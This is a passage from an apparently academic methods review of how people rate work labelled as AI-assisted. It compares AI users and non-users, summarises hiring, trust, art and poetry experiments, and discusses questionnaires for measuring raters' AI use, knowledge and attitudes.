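Butler and colleagues looked for mentions of AI in the optional written feedback, but did not ask the engineers whether they had noticed the AI sentence. AI came up in 28 of 238 comments on code with the AI label and in 7 of 236 comments on the rest, so at least some engineers had read the sentence, though how many is unknown. By the formula above, a penalty of −0.28 among those who noticed it would fit within the confidence interval only if fewer than about 46% of the engineers noticed. A share that low is possible, but the commit messages were short and the AI sentence took up a good part of each one.

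Differences in attention could also create a false difference between AI users and non-users. Suppose both groups take off 0.3 points when they notice a label saying that AI helped. If 90% of non-users notice the label but only 40% of users do, perhaps because AI assistance is routine to them, the average measured penalty will be 0.27 points for non-users and 0.12 for users. Users will seem much more tolerant of AI help even though the two groups have the same attitude toward it.

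Researchers can check for this by asking raters, after they have finished all the ratings, what the study told them about each author's use of AI. Asking after each work would draw attention to the label on the next one. Raters may also misunderstand the question. Butler and colleagues asked the engineers what level the author was, to test whether they had read the job title, and only 48.1% of the answers matched it. The researchers suspect that many engineers gave their own opinion of the author's ability instead. This mistake is less likely if the question begins "According to the information you were shown" and includes an option for "I don't remember".

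The main result should still include raters who fail the check of whether they remember the label. People who feel strongly about AI may be more likely to remember an AI label, so excluding raters who fail could bring back differences between the labelled groups that random assignment had removed. The study should also report the shares of AI users and non-users who noticed the label, and researchers should make the label more prominent if a pilot study shows that many people miss it.

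### Hiring and trust

Research on hiring gives some support to the results from software engineering. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of them, in which 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never used it. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate did.

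Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users. Because the managers were betting on performance, either preference could have been an honest forecast. But both groups chose from the same kinds of candidates, so at least one group must have misjudged which kind performed better or chosen for other reasons.

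In Gai's code-review study, adopters appeared neutral, whereas Reif's frequent users tended to favour people like themselves. Selecting only AI users as raters could therefore replace a penalty for AI use with a bonus.

The task matters too. In another of Reif and colleagues' experiments, 1,006 participants assessed candidates for manual tasks, such as taking notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who didn't use AI were more likely to think that candidates who did were lazy, and marked them down as a result, particularly for the manual tasks. When the work was digital and clearly suited to AI, the penalty disappeared, and candidates who used AI seemed slightly better suited to the job. Raters' reactions to AI-assisted emails may therefore be a poor guide to how the same people would react to AI-assisted wedding vows.

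Trust seems harder to restore. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust dropped 16% when they learned that a professor used AI for grading, and clients placed 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed using it.

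When Schilke and Reimann pooled their experiments, the loss of trust was smaller among people who had favourable attitudes toward technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Reimann said that people who were very familiar with AI and used it frequently also lost trust. The university's article gives no figures for this group, so they may have lost less trust than other people did.

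This seems to conflict with the results for Gai's adopters, but the raters were in different positions. The engineers were judging a colleague's competence from code they could inspect, while a student or client has a stake in how much effort another person puts in. A student who uses ChatGPT all day may still feel cheated by a professor who uses it to do the marking.

In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Younger participants reacted more strongly. Younger adults tend to use AI more, so this is the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity with AI reliably reduced the penalty. However, age is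 only a rough proxy for how much someone uses AI.

### Workers who penalised AI after using it themselves

An experiment on the freelance website Upwork is a clearer counterexample. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each choice, the workers saw an AI system's suggestion and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. The AI was right 85% of the time, which was better than any worker did alone.

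A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and these scores affected who got a second, better-paid job. Almog told some workers that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and told the others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's suggestion. To avoid looking dependent on AI, the second group switched less often (for 26.2% of the images, compared with 30.5% in the first group), which lowered their accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

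Almog later rehired some of the workers whose reliance on AI had been visible and had 93 of them act as evaluators. Each scored 20 real profiles of other workers from 0 to 100. The profiles showed only accuracy and reliance on AI. To encourage accurate forecasts, Almog matched each evaluator with one of the workers they had scored and paid the evaluator $0.25 for each of that worker's correct answers in the next job. Workers with higher scores were more likely to be matched.

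An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about 1 point, and an extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. If two workers both got 80% of the images right, but one switched to the AI's suggestion on 20% of the images and the other on 50%, the second would score about 11 points lower (30 × 0.36), as if they had got another 11% of the images wrong.

This penalty is hard to justify as a forecast of the next job, because everyone would have the AI's help again and following it generally raised accuracy. A worker who reached 80% with little help did have more skill of their own, which may be what evaluators had in mind, but the payment depended on the answers given after the AI had helped.

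All of the evaluators had used the AI for the same task and knew what it was like to be judged for it, but they still marked others down for relying on it. The experiment doesn't show whether their experience softened the penalty, because no inexperienced group scored the same profiles. Having their own reliance displayed may even have taught them that it counted against a worker. Each profile also showed only two numbers, so it was natural for the evaluators to use both.

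### Why users and non-users might differ

AI users were more lenient in some of these studies, and one of at least three possible explanations is that using AI changes people's minds. Someone who has worked with a coding assistant knows that its output needs checking and often fixing, and may therefore give the programmer more credit. This fits the results from Gai's engineers and Reif's managers. It would also explain why the difference shows up mainly in ratings of people, since knowing how much work AI leaves to its user matters more for judging the user than the product. But experience was clearly not enough to make Almog's evaluators or the frequent users in Schilke and Reimann's experiments lenient.

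Another possibility is that people use AI because they already approve of it. In a separate survey of 919 engineers, Gai and colleagues asked whether a manager who knew about their AI use would think less of their coding ability. Of those who expected little or no penalty, 61% had adopted the AI tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Almog's results suggest that people who expect such a penalty may also impose it on others. If so, a low opinion of AI users would lead people not to use AI, and their non-use would not be the cause of that opinion.

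Adopters also differ from non-adopters in gender and age. A year after Gai's company introduced its coding tool, 43% of the men and 31% of the women had tried it, and younger engineers were more likely to have tried it than older ones. Gai told Canadian HR Reporter, in *‘Competence penalty’*, that senior men who had not adopted AI were the most likely to impose the penalty. Some of the apparent effect of raters' AI use might therefore come from their seniority or gender.

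The Microsoft results offer some evidence against self-selection. Almost everyone there uses AI, so the users must include many people who would have avoided it at another company. If only enthusiasts were lenient towards AI work, these reluctant users should have produced a visible penalty. This reasoning holds only if the engineers noticed the label, and if sceptics were as likely as anyone else to work at Microsoft and volunteer for the study.

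Workplace norms could also be responsible. Using AI reveals very little about a person in a workplace where it is standard, but stands out where most people have never tried it. The Microsoft engineers were very comfortable with colleagues and managers knowing that they used AI to write code, averaging 6.17 on a 7-point scale. If norms are the explanation, the non-users at Microsoft would not have penalised AI either, but there were too few of them to tell.

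Company-wide norms can't explain the division at Gai's company, which officially encouraged both adopters and non-adopters to use the tool, but norms within teams could. A researcher can separate team norms from personal use by asking about both, as *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes. In its experiment, the software company Atlassian asked participants to describe their team's norms on AI, from "prohibited" to "celebrated".

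To settle whether using AI changes how people rate work, researchers could recruit people who rarely or never use AI, give a randomly chosen half of them a tool and several weeks of tasks to do with it, and then have everyone rate the same labelled work. The experiments described here all instead randomised the label, or whether an evaluator could see a worker's AI use, and then compared people who already differed in how much they used AI.

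The closest evidence comes from *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, in which participants were randomly assigned to interact with an AI or a person and then rated an unrelated caption written by another participant. Those who had interacted with the AI gave lower ratings (d = 0.24), and the results were much the same in a second study, whether or not the caption's author would learn of the rating. Previous experience with chatbots made no difference. This looks like a change in severity, because the participants were harsher on another person's work. It does not show how contact with AI affects ratings of AI-made work, and a few minutes with a chatbot is very different from a year of use. It is still a reason to avoid letting only some raters try a chatbot just before they begin.

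### Which raters to recruit

If the aim is to measure only the quality of the work, it is better to hide who made it than to look for raters who will ignore a label. When that is impossible, for example when a company's code review system automatically displays AI use, recruiting only raters who use AI is not a safe solution. These raters may favour people who use AI, as some of Reif's managers did, or penalise them, as Almog's evaluators did.

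A study of how people will receive AI-labelled work should use a panel with about the same share of AI users as the eventual audience. Suppose that 80% of the people who will judge a programmer's competence use AI. If they react like the engineers in Gai's study, the expected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × (−0.46), or about −0.11. A panel split evenly between users and non-users would give −0.24, more than twice as much. A study can recruit equal numbers of users and non-users to compare them, then weight the results to match the audience.

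"User" should mean someone who uses AI for the kind of work being rated. Someone who has tried a coding tool once may react differently from someone who relies on one every day, and neither has necessarily used AI to write fiction. The date of the study also matters because, as AI use spreads, people who refuse on principle are likely to make up a growing share of non-users. The difference that Gai and colleagues found at a company with 41% adoption may therefore not hold at one with 95%.

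Comparing the groups takes more raters than measuring the average label effect. If users and non-users are equally numerous, half of each group sees each label, and every rater gives one score, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of D standard deviations is roughly

N = (2.8 × 4 / D)²

Detecting the difference of 0.44 between Gai's two groups would take about 650 raters, and detecting half that difference would take about 2,600. A study with 100 raters that finds no significant difference between raters who use AI and those who don't therefore provides very little evidence about whether one exists.

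Raters should score each piece of work before they answer any questions about its author, and a study that doesn't need opinions of the author should not ask for them. Asking whether the author seems lazy encourages raters to think about how the work was produced, and they may still have that in mind when they score the next piece.

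## Raters' opinions of AI

A rater who dislikes AI may rate a picture lower after deciding that AI made it. Dislike may also change which pictures the rater suspects are AI-made, or which ones the rater likes. For example, someone tired of glossy AI images may come to dislike glossy images in general, and mark down a human illustrator's glossy picture without wondering who made it.

If a study labels all the work truthfully, raters have little reason to guess, so their opinions act mainly through how much they value AI work. If a study hides authorship, raters can still penalise the work they suspect. But this changes the AI–human gap only if they suspect one kind of work more often than the other:

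effect on the gap = penalty × (share of AI works believed AI-made − share of human works believed AI-made)

If a rater takes half a point off any work they believe is AI-made, and suspects 58% of the AI works and 37% of the human works, the average rating of the AI works falls by 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.1 points, relative to that of the human works. A rater who suspected both kinds equally often would lower both averages by the same amount, and would just seem harsh.

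### Favourite pictures and guesses about who made them

Those two percentages come from a test that Scott Alexander posted on the blog Astral Codex Ten in autumn 2024. Readers saw 50 pictures, 24 made by people and 26 by AI, and said whether a human or AI had made each one. The pictures ranged from Renaissance paintings to digital art, and Alexander had left out AI pictures with obvious faults, such as malformed hands. After judging the pictures, readers named their favourite and rated AI art "on an artistic level" from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

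*Beauty Is Human*, published in October 2026, analyses the answers of all 11,123 people who took the test. Of these, 9,152 named a favourite picture and had also judged who made it. They thought a human had made their favourite 76.6% of the time, while other respondents thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, the researchers found that respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite (95% confidence interval 21.3 to 22.9, or 19.6 to 24.6 after allowing for variation between pictures).

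For each of the 50 pictures, the people who liked it best were more likely than other respondents to think it was human-made. Even with *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture, 22% of the people who liked it best thought it was human-made, compared with only 9% of other respondents.

People recognising and liking famous paintings explains little of the effect. It was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), and it was 22.6 points among people who had never seen any of the pictures before. A fondness for a whole style also explains little of it. The effect was still 19 to 20 points when the researchers compared each favourite only with pictures that tended to fool or convince the same people.

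### What people who disliked AI art chose

The next table groups the respondents by their opinion of AI art. The last row shows how much more likely they were to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite.

| Opinion of AI art | 1 (most negative) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,106 | 1,891 | 2,181 | 2,620 | 1,270 |
| Correct answers, all pictures | 63.9% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 59.8% | 60.3% |
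| Chose an AI-made favourite | 47% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Of those, believed it was human-made | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| Other people who believed the same pictures were human-made | 54% | 52% | 47% | 43% | 38% |
| Favourite effect, in points | 24.8 | 24.7 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 16.6 |

Choosing at random would have produced an AI-made favourite 52% of the time, so even the people who most disliked AI art avoided it only slightly. Most of those who chose an AI picture believed a person had made it. In the most negative group, 37% had an AI-made favourite that they took for human work, about the same as the 34% in the most positive group.

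Respondents with the most negative opinions of AI were 24 percentage points more likely than those with the most positive opinions to believe that a human had made their favourite picture when it was AI-made. Much of this difference arose because the most negative respondents tended to choose AI pictures that looked human-made to other people too. Between respondents who chose the same picture, the difference was 8.9 points (4.2 to 13.7). It was 13.1 points for the 15 AI pictures that were reasonably popular with both groups.

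The most negative group was about as willing as the most positive to answer "human" overall, and somewhat better at telling the two kinds of picture apart, but its members were less likely to think that AI had made their favourite. Perhaps they didn't want to believe that AI had made a picture they liked. But they named their favourite after judging all 50 pictures, so they may have ruled out the ones they had already put down as AI. In that case, their opinion of AI art would have affected how much they valued those pictures, not their belief about who made them.

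People who think highly of AI art may also prefer how it looks, even when they don't recognise it. Among the favourites that respondents believed were human-made, 43% were by AI in the most negative group and 53% in the most positive. A penalty for believed AI authorship can't explain this difference, because these respondents thought a human had made the picture. The most positive group was slightly worse at spotting AI pictures, but a rough calculation suggests that this would account for only about three of the ten percentage points.

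The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take a deliberately difficult test, and they named a favourite picture rather than scoring all 50. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people with different opinions of AI would score mediocre work.

### Familiarity with human art and AI art

Respondents also described how familiar they were with human art and with AI art. This made less difference than one might expect.

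| | Respondents | Correct answers | Favourite effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human art: basically none | 1,512 | 59.0% | 20.0 |
| Human art: occasional | 5,142 | 60.1% | 22.7 |
| Human art: regular, perhaps an amateur artist | 2,074 | 63.1% | 20.5 |
| Human art: job or greatest passion | 379 | 66.9% | 22.8 |
| AI art: basically none | 1,429 | 58.1% | 21.8 |
| AI art: occasional | 6,629 | 60.9% | 22.8 |
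| AI art: regularly generates or critiques it | 1,003 | 64.9% | 18.0 |
| AI art: job or greatest passion | 63 | 63.9% | 7.4 |

People who liked a picture were more likely to think a human had made it. This link was no weaker among people who knew more about human art, but it seems weaker among people who regularly work with AI images.

The striking result in the last row comes from only 63 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 17 points, so the true figure could be close to zero or close to that of the regular users above it. The researchers also compared many groups without registering the comparisons in advance, which makes an occasional extreme result more likely. The result is worth testing again in a larger sample, but it is not a reason to recruit AI artists as unbiased raters.

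### Poems with and without a named author

An experiment with poems allows a comparison between raters who were told who wrote each poem and raters who guessed. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery asked 696 people to rate ten poems on 14 qualities, using 7-point scales. Five poems were by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the styles of other poets. The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. They told one group that each poem was by a named poet and another that each was by an AI program. They told the remaining 230 people nothing about who wrote the poems, but asked them after they rated each one whether it was by a human or AI.

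People who thought they were reading AI poems gave lower scores for 13 of the qualities they rated, whoever had written the poems, according to Nature Asia. *Beauty Is Human* reanalyses the data, focusing on the scores for how good each poem was. Telling people that a poet, rather than an AI program, had written the poems raised this score by 0.81 points. People who were told nothing about who wrote the poems gave those they believed were by humans 0.89 points more than those they believed were by AI, after adjustment for differences between the poems and between the readers.

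The closeness of the two figures doesn't show that a guess affects a score as much as a label does. The human label also named a well-known poet, so part of the 0.81 may be a bonus for fame, as in Gu and Li's experiment with paintings. A guess is also usually less certain than a label, so it should move the score less. If so, some of the 0.89 must have another source, such as readers deciding that a poem was too good to be by AI. For each extra point in a poem's score, the chance that the reader would call it human was 11.5 percentage points higher.

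Participants gave their scores before they answered the question about authorship, but it is still unclear whether their scores influenced their guesses about authorship or the reverse. The consent page had told them that the study was about perceptions of authorship, so they may have been guessing as they read.

Whatever the cause, these guesses had little effect on the gap between the ratings of AI and human poems. The readers who were told nothing gave the AI poems 5.30 and the human poems 4.18, a gap of 1.12 in AI's favour. They believed that AI had written 39% of the AI poems and 45% of the human ones. Even if believed authorship had caused the whole 0.89-point difference, it would have changed the gap by only −0.89 × (0.39 − 0.45), or about +0.05. Any prejudice against AI would have slightly helped the AI poems, because readers attributed the human poems to AI more often. Porter and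 Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier for non-experts to follow, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

### Beliefs about creativity and attitudes toward technology

Some people think that only humans can be creative, and this belief may affect their ratings more than a general dislike of AI does. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 1,708 participants liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. They also found it less creative and felt less awe, especially if they believed strongly that creativity is uniquely human. The researchers argue that AI art threatens this belief and that people devalue the art to defend the belief. A simpler explanation is that people want art to be authentic, as the readers in Raj and colleagues' experiments seemed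 to.

If beliefs about the maker cause the penalty, it should be largest for qualities that depend on the maker, and two experiments roughly fit this prediction. Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed 149 people 30 AI-made paintings with randomly assigned labels. The human label raised ratings of liking (d = 0.17) and beauty (0.22) less than ratings of profundity (0.47) and monetary worth (0.61). Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, found a similar difference in an experiment with 119 people and 28 images. The effect was 0.57 for how expensive an image seemed and 0.48 for skill, but only 0.21 for how bright it was. Raters' opinions of AI can therefore affect the results more in a study that asks about skill or price than in one that asks about colour.

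Even people who don't dislike AI seem to rate work lower when they believe AI made it. Horton and colleagues found this penalty across six experiments with 2,965 participants, regardless of how participants felt about AI overall. Choosing raters with neutral opinions of AI may therefore reduce the penalty but not remove it.

Opinions about AI can also raise the scores of human work. In two of these experiments, participants rated the second of two paintings, which had a human label, more highly when the first had an AI label than when the first also had a human label. The simple model of a score sets the AI term to zero for human-made work, so it leaves out this effect. When each rater sees both labels, part of the measured label effect may therefore come from higher scores for the human work.

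In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias toward AI-generated artworks*, Grassini and Koivisto (2024) looked at a wider range of traits. They asked 201 British adults to rate 20 human-made images and 20 from Midjourney, an image generator, on how much they liked each image and how likely they thought it was that AI had made it. The participants couldn't tell the two kinds apart. They liked the AI images more on average (59.2 against 47.3 out of 100) but gave lower scores to the images they thought were by AI.

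This drop was larger among people who saw creativity as an important part of who they were, and smaller among people with a positive attitude toward technology. Neither trait made much difference, as each had a coefficient in the researchers' model less than a quarter the size of the one for believed authorship. Empathy and interest in art made no detectable difference to the drop. The paper is inconsistent about openness to experience, a personality trait that often goes with an interest in art. More open people showed a larger drop in the results section, but the discussion describes them as more accepting of images they thought were by AI, so the study is not good evidence for either claim.

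Later studies have repeated the main finding, though not these differences between people. In *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, students gave lower creativity scores to poems and oil paintings they believed were by AI, regardless of who had made them. They identified the source correctly 54.6% of the time for poems and 40.6% for paintings.

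Findings on age are mixed, so a rater's age is a poor substitute for asking their opinion of AI. Grassini and Koivisto found a larger drop in ratings among older people, whereas Bellaiche and colleagues found no relationship between age and the label effect. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* reports that the bias varied with age in studies of knowledge and meaning.

### Raters whose jobs AI threatens

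Illustrators who are losing commissions to image generators have a reason to rate AI pictures low that most raters don't. It is difficult to test whether this affects their ratings, because the people with the most to lose usually also know the most about the work. If illustrators give AI pictures low ratings, they may be protecting their trade or noticing faults that other people miss.

Horton and colleagues asked 789 participants about their backgrounds in art and technology, including whether they had ever worked in a job dealing mainly with the visual arts. Accounting for these backgrounds hardly changed the results. Human work got a boost when it followed an AI-labelled painting, and this boost was slightly larger among people with more artistic experience, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). This is only an indirect test of whether a threat to raters' jobs affects their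 ratings, because some people with arts experience, such as a former gallery manager, may have little to fear from AI.

In the 50-picture test, the 379 people who called art their job or greatest passion showed a favourite effect within about a point of everyone else's. This group mixes professionals with devoted amateurs, and nobody asked whether they earned a living from art. The MFA-trained writers in Chakrabarty's experiment presumably had a stake in human writing, yet they preferred the fine-tuned AI excerpts when they didn't know who had written them. Their feelings about their own prospects could still have affected their scores if the excerpts had been labelled.

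The participants in *Eyes can tell* preferred work they thought was made by humans, even though they were not artists themselves. The researchers doubted that the participants' fear for their jobs was the reason, but did not test this directly.

A better test would recruit people with similar expertise but different financial stakes in AI, such as freelance illustrators and art historians, and show them the same pictures, labeled at random as AI-made or human-made. If fear of losing income makes raters harsher, the AI label should lower ratings more among the illustrators. The two groups might also differ in other ways, so it would help to ask how much work each person had lost to AI.

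### Opinions that change during a study

Scoring the work may shape raters' opinions of AI, particularly if researchers ask for those opinions at the end, although a correlation between the two is usually taken to mean that the opinions shaped the scores. Suppose someone taking the 50-picture test decides that AI made their favourite picture. When asked a few minutes later what they think of AI art, they may well rate it higher than they would have before the test, because they now believe AI made the best picture they have just seen. Someone who thinks a human made their favourite gets no such reason to think well of AI. This alone could produce some of the correlation between having a low opinion of AI art and believing that one's favourite is human-made, even if both groups started with identical opinions.

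In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) tested whether seeing AI art changes people's opinions of AI. They randomly assigned 470 Americans to see an AI-made picture labelled as AI art, an AI-made picture credited to an invented human artist, or no picture, and then asked all of them about AI. The AI label lowered appreciation of the picture from 4.93 to 4.32 on a 7-point scale, but the three groups' later opinions of AI did not differ significantly. They were about equally willing to accept AI as an artist and about equally worried that it would threaten people's jobs and welfare.

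This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who ask about opinions last, but raters often see dozens of pictures rather than one. Malecki and colleagues also cite experiments by Gabbiadini and colleagues in which text, music or art attributed to AI did make people feel more threatened by AI.

A group's average opinion of AI can also stay the same while individual opinions shift in opposite directions. Among people who saw the AI label, those who appreciated the picture more were more willing to accept AI as an artist (a correlation of 0.49). They also saw AI as less of a threat to jobs and welfare, although this relationship was weak. Among people who thought a human had made the picture, appreciation was almost unrelated to accepting AI as an artist (0.07). Perhaps people who enjoyed the AI picture thought better of AI afterwards, while those who disliked it thought worse. Or people who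 already accepted AI as an artist may have been more inclined to enjoy the picture. Malecki and colleagues asked about AI only once, after showing the picture, so their data fit either explanation.

If raters gave their opinions of AI before scoring the work, the scoring could not have changed those opinions. This would not show that the opinions caused the scores, because people who dislike AI art may also differ in taste, training or age. The order of questions also doesn't settle whether liking a work affects guesses about its authorship or the reverse, because people can form an opinion of a work and guess who made it at the same time, whichever they report first. *Beauty Is Human* describes an experiment with 65 people and 60 images in which Chamberlain and colleagues randomly varied which question came first. In both orders, participants gave lower ratings to the images they thought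 were computer-generated.

Experiments with randomly assigned authorship labels show that beliefs about authorship can change scores, but they do not show whether enjoyment also changes beliefs. *Beauty Is Human* proposes an experiment that could help answer this. Researchers would expose people to an unrelated source of pleasure, such as background music, while they looked at a work, and remind some of them that it might be affecting their mood. If people treat their enjoyment as evidence that a human made the work, the reminder should weaken the link between liking the work and believing a human made it. If their beliefs about the maker produce the enjoyment instead, the reminder should make little difference.

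## Asking raters about their background

Raj and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with ChatGPT and similar tools. Someone might answer "very" because they use a chatbot every day or because they know how one works. A background questionnaire should ask about use and understanding separately, and also about domain expertise and attitude toward AI.

### How often, for what, and with which tool

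Asking raters whether they have used AI no longer divides them into useful groups. All 69 people who read research abstracts for *LLM or Human?* (2026) had used it. A yes-or-no question would also have put nearly all the Microsoft engineers in one group, but asking how often they used AI to generate code divided them much more evenly.

Raters interpret words like "often" differently, so it is better to ask about a definite period. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the last six months, with answers from "never" to "on a weekly basis". The top answer is now too low, because it would group someone who asks a chatbot one question a week with someone who works with it all day.

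The researchers combined the five answers into one score. This suited their purpose, but in a study of short stories the score would count using a sleep-tracking app as much as using a writing assistant. Raters should therefore say how often they use AI for the kind of work they are about to judge. Knowing which tool they use also helps, because someone who has spent a year with the model that wrote the stories may recognise its style.

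### Testing what raters know

Self-ratings are a poor measure of raters' AI knowledge, though they are the easiest to collect. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which people both rated their own AI knowledge and took a test of it. The average correlation between self-ratings and test scores was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). Even at the top of that range, self-ratings would account for less than 3% of the variation in test scores.

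All three studies came from one research programme and used the same family of self-rating questionnaires, and the largest reports a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other. But other researchers have found similar results using different questions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan 15 self-ratings and a 25-question test. One self-rating was "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." One test question asked which of four classroom tasks called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new designs for characters in a video game. Correlations between the self-rated and tested parts ranged from 0.07 to 0.24.

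Some of the teachers overestimated their knowledge and others underestimated it, so researchers can't correct self-ratings by lowering them all by the same amount. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-ratings were unrelated to how well they managed their use of a chatbot or performed on a science task.

Two tests are short enough for a rating study. AICOS-S has 12 questions and norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median score was 8. GLAT has 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI, and its developers validated it with 355 students. GLAT scores predicted people's performance on tasks with AI better than their own estimates of their skill did. GLAT is also somewhat more reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for AICOS-S. (Alpha measures how consistently the questions in a test or scale go together, up to a maximum of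 1.) Online raters can ask a chatbot for the answers to either test, so a time limit is sensible.

### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more enthusiastic about it. When Tully and colleagues asked 301 people online, 64% predicted this and 17% predicted the opposite. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

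The researchers then ran seven studies and found that people who knew less about AI were generally more inclined to use it or have it do things. One study compared 27 countries. The others tested individuals, with either 25 multiple-choice questions the researchers had developed or 17 that ChatGPT and Claude had written to cover a published list of competencies.

The result held for several measures of receptivity. Undergraduates with lower test scores were more willing to have a chatbot help with writing assignments. In the survey about the last six months, people with lower scores reported using AI more. Among 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population, those with lower scores tended to prefer AI to a person more strongly for five tasks, including creating a recipe and coming up with a funny story. Each extra correct answer was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.10 points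 lower on a 7-point scale.

Based on the published statistics, knowledge accounted for about 10% of the variation in preferences in the US sample, but only about 0.5% in a study of 1,000 people that asked general questions about AI products.

Tully and colleagues propose that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who thinks that judging a joke takes a sense of humour may be awed when a machine does it, while someone who understands pattern matching is less impressed. Participants who scored lower agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this statistically accounted for part of the link. But in the study of 1,000 people, those who knew less also thought AI was less capable and feared it more.

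The best evidence for this explanation is an experiment with another 1,006 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consider either ten tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, or ten related tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. Each extra correct answer lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points for the first kind of task and raised it by 0.08 points for the second.

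Careless answers may have inflated some of these results. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and average 3 on a 5-point scale of AI use. The average in the six-month survey was about 1.8, so random clickers would look like heavy users who know little. The researchers used attention checks to remove such people, but simple checks don't catch everyone.

A bigger limitation for rating studies is that being receptive to AI is different from scoring its work highly. A person may like the idea of AI writing a funny story and still find the story unfunny. The studies are a reason to measure raters' AI knowledge, but they don't show that raters who know less will give AI work higher scores. Any such effect could also run in opposite directions for fiction and fact-checking.

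### How one familiarity score can hide two effects

Suppose that heavy AI use raises a rater's scores for AI work by 0.3 points, and that high AI knowledge lowers them by 0.3 points. Suppose also that a researcher measures familiarity by giving each rater one point for heavy use and another for high knowledge.

| Rater | Familiarity score | Effect on scores for AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Light use, low knowledge | 0 | 0 |
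| Heavy use, low knowledge | 1 | +0.3 |
| Light use, high knowledge | 1 | −0.3 |
| Heavy use, high knowledge | 2 | 0 |

If the two middle groups are the same size, the average effect is zero at every level of familiarity. The researcher would conclude that experience with AI makes no difference, even though two of the four groups have an AI term of +0.3 or −0.3 points. Separate questions about use and knowledge would reveal both effects.

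The numbers are invented, and real effects would rarely cancel so neatly. But partial cancelling is enough to make a combined score look weak, so a study that finds "no effect of AI familiarity" may have this problem.

### Scales for attitudes toward AI

Researchers can use several existing scales to measure attitudes toward AI. *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Schepman and Rodway, 2022) tested a 20-statement scale with 304 British adults. *Development and validation of the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4)* (Grassini, 2023) presents a scale with only four statements, such as "I believe that AI will improve my life", which people rate from 1 to 10. *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) introduces ATTARI-12, which covers thoughts, feelings and behaviour.

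| Scale | Statements | Result | Alpha | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIS | 20 | Separate positive and negative scores | 0.88 and 0.82 | Length |
| AIAS-4 | 4 | One score | 0.90 | Nothing about fear |
| ATTARI-12 | 12 | One score | 0.89 to 0.93 | Can't separate mixed feelings from indifference |

Grassini originally included a fifth statement, that AI is a threat to humans, but dropped it because it correlated poorly with the others. This made the scale more consistent but narrower. One of the remaining statements is "I think I will use AI technology in the future", so AIAS-4 partly measures expected use. This overlap matters for a study that compares the effects of use and attitude.

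The developers disagree about whether attitudes need one score or two. Stein and colleagues argue that accepting AI and fearing it are opposite ends of the same range. Schepman and Rodway found that their positive and negative scores correlated at only 0.40, so many people who see large benefits also have serious worries. Some of this separation may come from wording, because the positive score uses only favourable statements and the negative score only unfavourable ones. Stein and colleagues found a clear wording effect in their own scale, which mixes both kinds of statement.

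Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were both more receptive to it and more afraid of it, which is a reason to use two scores. A single score could put these people in the middle, along with people who have no strong feelings about AI. Researchers can get two scores from ten statements instead of 20 by using the short version in Schepman and Rodway's *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2026). They checked it with a representative sample of 500 people in the UK.

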